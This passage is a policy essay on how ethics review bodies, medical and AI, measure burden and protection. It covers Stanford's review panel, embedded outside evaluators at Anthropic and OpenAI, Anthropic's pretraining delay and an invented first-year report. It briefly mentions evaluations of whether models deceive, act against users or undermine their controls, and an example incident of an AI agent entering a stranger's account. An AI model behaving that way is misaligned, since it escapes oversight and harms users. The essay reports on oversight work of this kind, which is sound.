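Some people reject any weighing of burden against harm prevented. When Whitney and Schneider published their formula, First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011) objected that, since the Nuremberg Code, protecting research subjects had always been considered more important than getting treatments into use quickly. The article described weighing the two as a sign that medicine was becoming more utilitarian. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code (1964), takes a similar position. In its current wording, the goals of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants", and its principles still apply in a public health emergency, when new treatments are most urgent.

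The objection is a strong one against a simple count of lives, because a researcher who enrolls people without asking has wronged them even if nobody is hurt, and a count of injuries leaves out that wrong. Dahlmann also asks whether a life-year taken in the drug figures is worth the same as a life-year added. Someone who thinks it isn't can still use the figures by giving more weight to life-years taken. If the loss is the worst-case 56,000 life-years and the gain is the estimated 140,000 to 310,000, the benefit of faster drug review outweighs the harm only if a life-year taken counts for less than about 2.5 to 5.5 times as much as one added. Someone who thinks rights are absolute won't accept any such multiplier.

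Even if the right to informed consent is absolute, review can take longer than protecting that right requires. If two boards require the same consent, and one takes 20 days while the other takes 60, the extra 40 days don't protect anyone's rights. Nor does paperwork that makes a study harder to understand. A board can treat consent as fixed and still look for the least burdensome way to secure it, and most of the burden described in earlier sections could be reduced this way. The board should then report violations of consent separately, without putting a price on them.

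Burden is hardest to weigh against harm prevented when consent itself causes the delay. In *The Python's Embrace*, Whitney (2012) gives the example of SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels in premature babies. All 18 boards that reviewed it required the parents' consent, although doctors routinely gave the same treatments without asking. Getting consent cost $200,000. If three-quarters of the eligible babies who were left out had taken part, enrollment would have taken 18 months instead of 48. These babies were also more likely to die than those enrolled, and their mothers were less likely to be white or insured, so the results applied less well to the families most at risk. Whitney concludes that a regulatory system is legitimate only if its benefits exceed its costs, and that if the critics' accounting is right, the logical response is to abolish the review system.

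A year later, federal regulators faulted the same trial for telling parents too little. The 30-month delay Whitney describes was serious because doctors were treating other premature babies without knowing which oxygen level was safer. It is a good reason to consider a shorter conversation with parents, or a public rule for trials that compare two standard treatments. But it doesn't show that parents had no claim to be asked, which depends on what researchers owe the families they approach. The people who decide that question should know how many months their answer will delay research.

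## What have AI review bodies measured and published so far?

AI review bodies have published a fair amount about which projects they review and the concerns they raise, much less about what researchers changed, and hardly anything about the burden of review or about harm. The most detailed record comes from Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review and covers only the panel's first year.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

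Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the panel, attached it to a university institute that runs grant competitions because Stanford researchers often seek funding. Applicants submit a proposal and a short statement describing risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks. The panel added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely.

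The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends only those to the panel. At least two faculty members from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then either recommends the proposal or asks the researchers to respond to its comments, and the institute releases no money until this process ends. The panel can recommend a refusal, but the institute makes the final decision.

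In its first year the panel reviewed 6 large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects (39% of the total) to respond, and eventually supported all 41. Its refusal rate of zero is as ambiguous as a low rate is for a medical board. The panel also treats refusal as a last resort, and it never sees proposals that fail on merit.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common:

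| Issue | Researchers raised it | Panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving a wide range of people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse of the technology by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised at least one issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 proposals (74%). This figure is more informative than a modification rate because it gives some idea of what researchers would have overlooked without review. But in 18 of those 26 cases the panel didn't ask for a response, so the researchers were free to ignore the comment. Panelists suggested a specific remedy for only 6 proposals.

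One team, for example, planned to build models that analyze satellite images for work on sustainability. The researchers recognized that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance, but thought such states already had better data. The panel objected that naming the danger did not prevent misuse, but approved the proposal without requiring a response.

Some of the commitments the panel secured are easier to check than others. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, partly to avoid displacing teachers, and to test them on diverse groups of students. An evaluator could check both by examining the finished tutors. Another team, developing a way to sense stress at work, agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. An evaluator could easily check the papers, but would struggle to find out whether any employer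 spied on its staff less as a result.

### What the Stanford survey shows

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked to respond. All respondents were willing to submit to the panel again, although 37% of those who had passed review without being asked to respond would do so only if the funder required it.

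The 58% is a rough figure. If it represents about 13 of the 23 projects that replied, the share for all 35 could be from 37% to 71%, depending on the 12 that didn't. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked every team for a response.

Interviews with 16 of the grantees suggest a smaller effect. Only four could name a concrete change they had made. Two of the four described significant changes, and one of these two, an engineer, was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to influence work that had barely started. Five saw no effect, and the remaining grantee had already collected the data that worried the panel.

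The survey didn't measure harm. Its closest question was whether the review had made public criticism of the project less likely, and 73% agreed. But a harmful project can avoid criticism if nobody notices the harm. Bernstein and colleagues also caution that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had chosen this grant program because of the review.

The panel plans to look at each project again when the researchers file their annual grant report. It could then compare its original 1-to-5 ratings with any problems that had appeared. The first-year results came too early to include this comparison.

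### Conference review and internal boards

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, requires authors to address ethics in the papers they submit. Bernstein and colleagues consider this worthwhile but late, because researchers have already chosen their data and methods by the time they submit. The selection of papers for ethics review also seems unreliable, since two sets of committees in the conference's 2021 experiment mostly flagged different papers.

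Companies and public agencies have their own boards, but publish little about them. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of them described an internal committee that reviewed their organization's algorithms. Four of these committees were in health care, two in finance, one in a technology company and one in government. Five of the committees could stop an algorithm, and three could only give advice.

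Nearly all the interviewees found it hard to say what success would mean for such a board. Only four of the eight boards had a measure that anyone could name:

- One health board counted approvals and the issues it caught before an algorithm went into use.
- Another health board counted registered tools, reviews and their outcomes.
- One finance board counted findings that were overdue for a fix.
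- The other finance board treated the absence of public failures as success.

Of these measures, the number of issues caught comes closest to measuring protective benefit, though it would need a severity rating and some idea of who else would have caught each issue. It may also have been partly an aspiration, because two interviewees said they would like to start tracking such catches. The absence of public failures is the weakest measure, since a careless board can go years without a public failure. Nobody could say what score on any of these measures would be good enough.

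The interviews also give a little information on burden. One person in finance said that a low-risk algorithm could be approved almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. In health care, approval could take more than a year for an algorithm that would work with electronic health records. Seven of the 17 said that people in their organizations thought this kind of governance lost money because it slowed development, but the study includes no estimate of how much.

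Poor measurement can hurt reviewers. According to one interviewee, responsible AI staff are often among the first to lose their jobs, because employers judge them by the code they produce and can't see the failures they prevent. Copying medical review boards (IRBs) wouldn't solve this problem, because no study has shown that IRBs make research safer for participants, although Hadley and colleagues describe this as proven.

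The table compares the figures from these three sources:

| Quantity | Stanford panel, first year | NeurIPS ethics flags, 2021 experiment | Eight internal boards, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 41 proposals | 22 or 23 of 882 papers | Some boards keep counts, but the study gives no totals |
| Time | Not given | Not measured | Almost instant to over a year, from two interviewees |
| Changes | 16 teams had to respond; 4 of 16 interviewees named a change | Not measured | No totals |
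| Refusals | None | Not measured | No totals |
| Incidents | No follow-up yet | Not measured | No totals |
| Cost | Not given | Not measured | Not given |

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators examine a company's models and safeguards and publish what they find. They aren't review bodies in the usual sense because no project needs their approval, so their work won't produce modification or refusal rates. But they can check safety claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust.

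Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started its embedded evaluations with the consulting firm Accenture. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes a rare cost figure. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This is a forecast of total investment, so it can't be converted into a cost per model or per problem found. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

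Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic, using its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

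METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published under these terms three weeks later, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's redactions are a serious limitation because readers can't check the reasoning. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than they can learn from most IRB records.

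OpenAI announced its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The projects are short and narrowly defined. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work assessing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

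OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the program looked much more restrictive to NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, if Apollo is right, it may be unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior.

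The dispute matters to later readers of the results because a report of no serious problems would mean much less if the assessors had seen only a small part of the training. Under its agreement, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to find out how much of the training it saw.

### What the White House Accord requires

More companies have promised outside audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring of those controls, independent audits and oversight by the company's board.

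According to Anthropic's October update, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Free Press Journal reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

In Donabedian's terms, all of this is structure and process. A company can hire an auditor and involve its board without anyone learning how long its reviews take, what they cost or whether they prevent harm. None of the four layers requires such figures. Federal legislation could add that requirement, and this would be easier before each company has settled on its own way of counting.

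### A six-week delay and its estimated effect

Anthropic's announcements of November 30 led outsiders to publish estimates of what a safety measure would achieve within two days, which was unusual. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI development and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

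The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and other projects.

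The second step was a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the aim is to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group adds a policy to a computer model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and measures how much later each milestone arrives. The inputs are very uncertain, so the results cover a wide range and the group reports the middle one.

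A delay of at least 42 days shrinks to 2 or 3 days mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than it would have been in November. Hunter similarly argued that researchers work on other things while they wait for ethics review. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

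The waiting period has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two results are broadly consistent but not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They say the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

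### What the estimate leaves out

The 2 to 3 days is an estimate of how long capabilities are postponed, not a measure of the burden or benefit of that delay. Delay is a burden in a drug trial, but here it is partly the goal, because it leaves more time to prepare for dangerous AI. It also postpones the technology's benefits, so whether the delay is good or bad overall depends on how dangerous someone thinks the next models will be.

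People also disagree about how much a few days are worth. Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would gain much less time than that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland says its effect is non-negligible and that it gives Anthropic practice with waiting periods.

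The burden on Anthropic could be much larger than the estimate of 2 to 3 days suggests. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, because the next Claude model might reach customers six weeks late while later models, which benefit from research done in the meantime, are hardly late at all. The estimate also covers only the training delay, not the effect of moving 100 people to other work.

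Most importantly, the model omits the benefit Anthropic was seeking. It estimates when capabilities arrive, so it can't measure whether the extra weeks made the weights harder to steal or the next model better aligned. Those improvements could easily matter more than the 2 to 3 days.

A break-even calculation shows how small the benefits could be and still justify the delay. Suppose the delay costs $1 billion in lost business, and theft of the new model would cause $100 billion in harm. The delay would break even if it lowered the chance of theft by one percentage point. Both amounts are invented, but security experts could at least discuss whether six weeks of work is likely to reduce the chance that much.

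METR's team at Anthropic could help answer that question by testing the security of the weights before and after the delay. It could then report whether security had improved and by how much, although Anthropic might redact the details. The team would still have to ask which improvements Anthropic would have made by January anyway.

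## What should an AI review body measure and publish in its first year?

From its first day, a new AI review body can collect evidence that medical boards still lack after fifty years. Lynch lists four official calls between 1998 and 2023 for ways to assess whether research protections work, but they have had little result. An AI body that puts off measurement will also lack evidence, because some of the most useful facts are available only before review begins or at the moment of a decision.

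The proposals for precedents and open records come from the literature on medical boards. The set of twelve measures, the decision rules and the publication schedule are inferences from what has gone wrong in medicine, and none of the AI review bodies described earlier has tried them.

### Before the first proposal arrives

The body first needs a baseline record of how research went without review. For each comparable project from the year before launch, it should record when the researchers finished their plan, when work began, how many hours existing checks took, and what incidents occurred over the next 12 months. An incident might be an AI agent getting into a stranger's account during a test, or a leak of personal data.

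A baseline is hard to reconstruct later because few researchers write down the day a plan was ready, and after two years they won't remember it. Minor incidents are even easier to lose, because the team fixes the problem and moves on, and the logs expire. Once every project goes through review, there are also no new unreviewed projects to study.

For *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014), three office employees at a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand extracted data from old files on 45 months of ethics reviews and cross-checked one another's work. The files provided approval times and the ethical issues that members had raised, but not what happened to participants. The study's "outcome" measures were things like approval rates and researchers' comments.

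A baseline can be simple. The Health Research Authority's newsletter, *HRA Latest*, reports that researchers had involved patients or the public in 74% of a sample drawn from the nearly 4,000 UK studies that won ethics approval in 2023. The HRA will use that figure to judge its later efforts to increase involvement.

Incidents are harder to compare than public involvement, because people may report more of them once a review body starts asking. Reports could double after the body launches even if research is no more dangerous than before. The body should therefore ask teams with and without review the same questions, and check system logs that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

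The body should also publish its measures, with exact definitions, before it has any results. If it has 12 independent measures, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of showing an improvement by luck alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A body that chose its headline measure afterwards would therefore have about a 46% chance of finding an improvement to report even if nothing had improved. Nobody could prove which measure it had originally intended to use.

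### A register with reasons

The body should keep a register of every proposal and open each entry on the day the proposal arrives. Otherwise, withdrawn and abandoned proposals will be missing from the figures, as they are from many published review times. Each entry should include the dates, risk level, decision, required changes and reasons, and eventually what became of the project. A list of approvals is also useful for later checks. Another issue of *HRA Latest*, for example, reports that researchers had publicly registered 92% of the UK clinical trials approved in 2023.

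The body should record its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. US rules require minutes to explain refusals and required changes, and to summarize disputed issues. Rosenfeld points out that a board that records only this much can't later assess the approvals nobody disputed. Those are the decisions an AI body would most want to reread after an incident. Without written reasons, it would have to rely on members' recall, which Stark warned at the OHRP and FDA webinar may be inaccurate.

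Written reasons can also serve as precedents. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) describes an early "decision bank" at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Canada, which sorted a board's past decisions by issue, such as consent or privacy. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends summarizing past cases so that outcomes don't depend on who is on the board. A group in England and Wales that advises on the use of medical records adopted this model.

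Systems of precedent have been harder to set up than their supporters hoped. In *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021) tried to develop a way to summarize decisions that would be comprehensive, valid, searchable and efficient. According to *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), none of the methods they tested met all four criteria, and they concluded that boards need to write the summaries while reviewing. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still lists the precedent system as in progress. A new body has an advantage because it has no backlog and can write summaries from its first meeting.

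Rosenfeld thinks a fairly small effort to categorize protocols, for example by intervention and risk level, would let boards easily find similar past cases. An AI review body could categorize proposals by the kind of model, whether the model can act outside a closed test environment, which dangerous skill is involved, who could be harmed, and what the researchers plan to release.

Having to write down reasons may also change decisions. In *Calls for IRB Transparency in a Closed-Door System* (Evans, 2019), Lynch says she sometimes can't justify on paper an opinion she has given in conversation, and wonders whether boards would reach the same decisions if they had to justify them in writing. An AI review body could test this by having two panels review the same submissions, requiring written reasons from only one, and comparing how many flaws each panel finds.

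The main danger of precedent is that it can preserve a mistake, or a decision that was right only at the time. Suppose a board lets researchers test whether a model can break into computer systems, because the model is too weak to do much damage. A year later, another team cites that decision in a proposal to test a far stronger model. Each precedent should therefore list the facts it depended on and lapse when those facts change. Rosenfeld considers inappropriately consistent decisions as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent ones. Software could repeat such mistakes more quickly. *Chat-IRB?* discusses a tool whose designers planned its consistency check with banks of past decisions in mind. An interviewer asked how the tool would deal with decisions that were biased or too cautious.

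### Twelve measures

SACHRP advises choosing measures that fit as closely as possible what people expect review to achieve. AEREO's *Recommendations* similarly give priority to assessments tied to participants' protection, such as whether an injury was avoidable, and warn against an "audit culture" that pursues metrics for their own sake. The following set covers both burden and protection:

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Frequency | Useful after |
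|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Days with the board and days with the researcher, separately | All proposals, including unfinished ones | Register | Quarterly | 1 year |
| Delay to start | Days from finished plan to start of work | Reviewed projects and baseline projects, separately | Project records | Yearly | 1 year |
| Cost | Money spent, and hours of staff, members and researchers | Proposals submitted | Accounts and sampled time logs | Quarterly | 1 year |
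| Decisions | Approvals, modifications and refusals | Proposals at each risk level | Register | Quarterly | 1 year |
| Coded changes | Proposals with each type of change | Approved proposals | Two outside coders | Yearly | 1 year |
| Withdrawals | Withdrawals for each reason | Proposals submitted | Outside interviewer | Quarterly | 1 year |
| Work not proposed | Researchers who gave up a project because of review | All researchers in the field or institution | Anonymous survey | Yearly | 1 year for a rough figure, 5 for a trend |
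| Detection rate | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws | Test proposals | Twice a year | 1 year overall, 5 by type of flaw |
| Agreement | Proposals on which two panels agree | Proposals reviewed twice | Duplicate review | Yearly | 1 year for a rough figure |
| Changes carried out | Required changes that researchers made | Changes inspected | Random inspections | Yearly | 1 to 2 years |
| Incidents | Minor and serious incidents, separately | Months of reviewed work and of unreviewed work | Logs and reports | Quarterly | 5 years for minor ones, longer for serious ones |
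| Appeals | Appeals made and appeals upheld | Refusals and required changes | Appeal panel | Yearly | 1 year for numbers, 5 for patterns |

Several of these measures have precedents in medicine. In Relias Media's *How IRBs can improve investigators' opinion*, the psychologist Gerald Koocher suggests publishing the average review time and the number of corrections required. GAO's recommendations mention test proposals and surveys of researchers. AEREO plans a study of "catches", meaning problems boards find that could have harmed participants' rights or welfare. Three other requirements are inferences from the gaps that make medical boards' records hard to interpret: counting unreviewed work, keeping unfinished files in the figures, and asking about research nobody proposed.

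### An invented first-year report

Suppose an AI review board receives 400 proposals in its first year. On the last day of the year, the register looks like this:

| Risk level | Submitted | Approved unchanged | Approved with changes | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 280 | 190 | 74 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Moderate | 80 | 22 | 42 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| High | 40 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
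| Total | 400 | 216 | 136 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

The other measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | Median of 24 days; the board accounted for 58% of all waiting days |
| Delay to start | Median of 40 days, compared with 21 in the baseline |
| Cost | $1 million for the office, plus 20,000 researcher hours worth $2 million |
| Coded changes | By most important change: 64 clerical, 25 consent wording, 25 study design, 22 risk reduction |
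| Withdrawals | 5 because of review, 9 for other reasons, 2 unexplained |
| Work not proposed | Of 600 researchers surveyed, 240 replied and 24 had given up a project because of review |
| Detection rate | 18 of 30 planted flaws, including 9 of the 12 serious ones |
| Agreement | Two panels agreed on 31 of 40 proposals about whether to require a substantive change or refuse |
| Changes carried out | 17 of 20 inspected |
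| Incidents | None serious; 5 minor ones in 352 approved projects, compared with 9 in 380 baseline projects |
| Appeals | 6, of which 2 succeeded |

The board can draw fairly firm conclusions about delay and spending. A typical project now starts about 19 days later than it would have before, if this year's projects resemble the baseline ones. The delay is shorter than the 24-day wait for a decision, probably because researchers do other preparation in the meantime. Without a baseline, the board would have had to guess how much of the wait delayed the start of projects. Spending and researchers' time come to $3 million, or $7,500 per proposal.

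The total burden is less certain because it includes delayed and abandoned research. Suppose experts estimate that cost at $2 million to $10 million, which makes the total $5 million to $13 million. If a serious incident would cost $200 million, review breaks even by preventing one every 15 to 40 years, and the first year's results can't show whether it will.

The board's decisions are a good reason to treat risk levels differently. The board refused only 1% of all submissions, but 3 of the 27 high-risk proposals it decided. Of the 22 proposals in which the most important change was a risk reduction, 20 were moderate- or high-risk, although those levels made up only 30% of submissions. The board can't yet claim that it prevented harm in those 22 projects, because nobody has estimated what would have happened without the changes.

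The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%, so the board almost certainly misses a substantial share of flaws like the planted ones. Its rate for serious flaws is 75%, but with an interval of 47% to 91%, the board can't conclude that it is better at finding serious flaws than minor ones. The kappa for agreement between panels is 0.55, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. That may be better than the English ethics committees managed, but 40 proposals are too few to be sure.

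The survey needs a follow-up because 60% of researchers didn't reply. Suppose an outside firm reaches a random sample of 45 of them, and 2 say they gave up a project because of review. Applying that rate to all 360 who didn't reply adds about 16 people to the 24 already counted, for a total of 40, or 7% of researchers. Because the follow-up is so small, the true total could easily be from 30 to 80. The board still wouldn't know whether the abandoned projects were valuable or dangerous.

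The incident figures are the easiest to misuse. Minor incidents occurred in 1.4% of reviewed projects and 2.4% of baseline projects, which a press release could describe as a 40% reduction. But the board followed every baseline project for 12 months, while the reviewed projects had been running for an average of only 5. Measured by time, the incident rate was higher with review, at 2.8 per thousand project-months (5 incidents in 1,760) compared with 2.0 without it (9 in 4,560). Chance could easily explain both differences, so the board should publish the counts and the months of follow-up and draw no conclusion about safety.

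More years of review will help less than the board might expect, because the baseline is fixed at 380 projects. If review halves the share of projects with a minor incident within 12 months, from 2.4% to 1.2%, the board would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, even after five years and about 1,760 approved projects. Pooling its baseline with those of four similar institutions, for a total of 1,900 projects, would have raised that chance to nearly 80%. Five years without a serious incident would show only that the rate of serious incidents was probably below about 1 in 590 projects.

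### Decision rules set in advance

Abdirisak's summary recommends that IRBs operate as learning systems, which collect data on how well they meet their goals and adjust continuously. One way to make sure that an AI body does adjust is to publish rules before launch that specify what it will do in response to particular results. The thresholds below are only examples:

| If | Then | In the invented first year |
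|---|---|---|
| The board decides at least 100 low-risk proposals of one kind without a refusal, design change or risk reduction | Exempt a random half of such proposals for a year | Triggered by 120 proposals to run published tests on public models |
| The board finds less than 70% of serious planted flaws | Add specialist reviewers and repeat the test | Not triggered (75%) |
| More than 10% of low-risk proposals spend over 30 days with the board | Add staff or simplify the form | Triggered (34 of 280, or 12%) |
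| Two panels disagree on more than 25% of proposals | Publish a policy on the most common cause | Not triggered (22.5%) |
| Researchers have not carried out more than 10% of inspected changes | Inspect every high-risk project | Triggered (3 of 20, or 15%) |

The exemption rule covers only low-risk proposals because some proposals could still have flaws even after review has changed nothing of substance in 120 of them. That result is compatible with a true rate of substantive changes of up to 2.5%. If the board finds only 60% of flaws, as many as 4.2% of these proposals could have one, or about 5 in 120. This is probably tolerable when the worst likely result is a wasted week of computing, but not when a single flaw could do serious harm.

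The board should continue to review half of these proposals because researchers may become less careful once they expect an exemption. Suppose 5% of the proposals become flawed. If the board reviewed only 12 of the next 120, it would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one flaw, compared with 84% if it reviewed 60. Choosing the 60 at random would also make the exemption a small randomized trial. A body could write similar rules to try deadlines, self-certification or audits after the fact.

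Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and when the numbers are small, chance can trigger a rule. If the board had missed one more serious flaw, its rate would have been 67% and it would have had to add specialists. After one year, the rules should therefore require only steps that are easy to take and reverse. Ending review of high-risk work would need much stronger evidence. The body should be free to depart from a rule if it publishes its reasons.

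### Who should see what, and when?

Lynch (2018), in *Opening Closed Doors*, divides transparency into three questions: to whom, about what, and by what mechanisms. She wants IRBs to share as much as confidentiality allows, partly because openness would make them more accountable and let others study them. AI research makes confidentiality harder, because some details could help an attacker or a competitor. A reasonable schedule would be:

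| Information | Public | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the twelve measures | Quarterly or yearly | At once |
| Summary of each decision, with reasons | 90 days after the decision, unless deferred | At once |
| Dangerous methods and trade secrets | When no longer sensitive | At once |
| Test proposals | After the board stops using them | At once |

The 90 days come from UK practice. Under its *Research Summary Deferrals Policy and Procedure*, the Health Research Authority expects to publish every application its ethics committees review, no earlier than 90 days after the final opinion letter. Researchers can ask for a deferral. An AI body could adopt the same system but make each deferral expire after a year unless someone renews it. It should also publish the number of deferred entries so readers know how much is missing.

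Some review bodies are already much more open than most IRBs. New Zealand's national committees let the public observe their meetings, according to the Health and Disability Ethics Committees' *Meeting dates, venues and minutes*. One of them, the Central Health and Disability Ethics Committee, posts its minutes after confirming them at the following meeting, according to its *Central minutes* page. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists new applications and covers overdue reviews and how the committee resolved complaints. *Opening Closed Doors* reports that Maryland requires IRBs to let anyone who asks inspect their final minutes within 30 days, though IRBs can redact confidential parts.

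The body should also publish its refusals. In 2025 the FDA began publishing batches of letters explaining why it hasn't approved a drug, and it has committed to releasing new ones as it issues them. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes an expert who considers non-approvals a source of knowledge. AI researchers could likewise learn from refusals how to design safer studies. But a detailed list of refused AI projects could give ideas to people who want to do harm, so the body could publish the type of danger and the missing safeguard, and leave out the method.

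Even totals can reveal secrets. If only one company is working on a certain kind of model and a table shows one high-risk proposal in that category, competitors can tell what the company is doing. The body can combine small categories in the published table until each has at least five proposals from at least three organizations, and give the evaluator the full table.

Evaluator access should be a condition of the regime from the start, because review bodies often refuse researchers who ask later. Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* describes a study of single IRBs for multisite trials in which only about 40% of the boards agreed to take part (82% of academic boards but 23% of commercial ones). Some that refused full participation cited confidentiality or a lack of time. The boards that volunteer may also be the ones with the least to hide. An AI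 body's evaluator should be able to read any file and publish conclusions without the body's approval. The evaluator should also have the right to disclose any redactions, as METR had at Anthropic.

Openness has drawbacks. Lynch told Evans that redacting records takes work and that boards reasonably worry that lawyers will use detailed minutes against them. Her article notes, however, that lawsuits over research are relatively infrequent. Members may also speak less freely if they expect the public to read what they say. Publishing the board's reasons without attributing remarks to individuals would mostly avoid that problem.

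### When the models change

A baseline can quickly become outdated because the AI models researchers use may be far more capable a year later. If incidents double, review may have failed, or it may have prevented a larger increase. The body can't tell which from its original baseline alone.

The review body can maintain an up-to-date comparison group by continuing to track some unreviewed work, such as the randomly exempted half of a low-risk category. If incidents rise equally in exempt and reviewed projects, new models are a more likely cause than worse review. This works only for low-risk research. For riskier work, the body could record which model each project used and compare projects that used the same one, or stagger the introduction of review.

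The test proposals need updating too, but the board should keep some old ones. Suppose it found 60% of the flaws last year. This year it finds 60% of the flaws in 15 proposals equivalent to last year's, and 30% of the flaws in 15 proposals about new kinds of AI agents. Its skill at the old task probably hasn't changed, and it needs reviewers who understand agents. If all 30 proposals had been new, the overall rate would have fallen and nobody would know why. The old proposals should be disguised so that members don't recognize them.

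### Gaming and the cost of measuring

The best protection against gaming is to publish measures that are hard to improve at the same time by cheating. A board can reduce its waiting time by reading less carefully, but its detection rate should then fall. It can raise its count of risk reductions by exaggerating trivial dangers, but outside coders would reject many of those reductions. Whoever runs the test proposals should not report to the board's chair.

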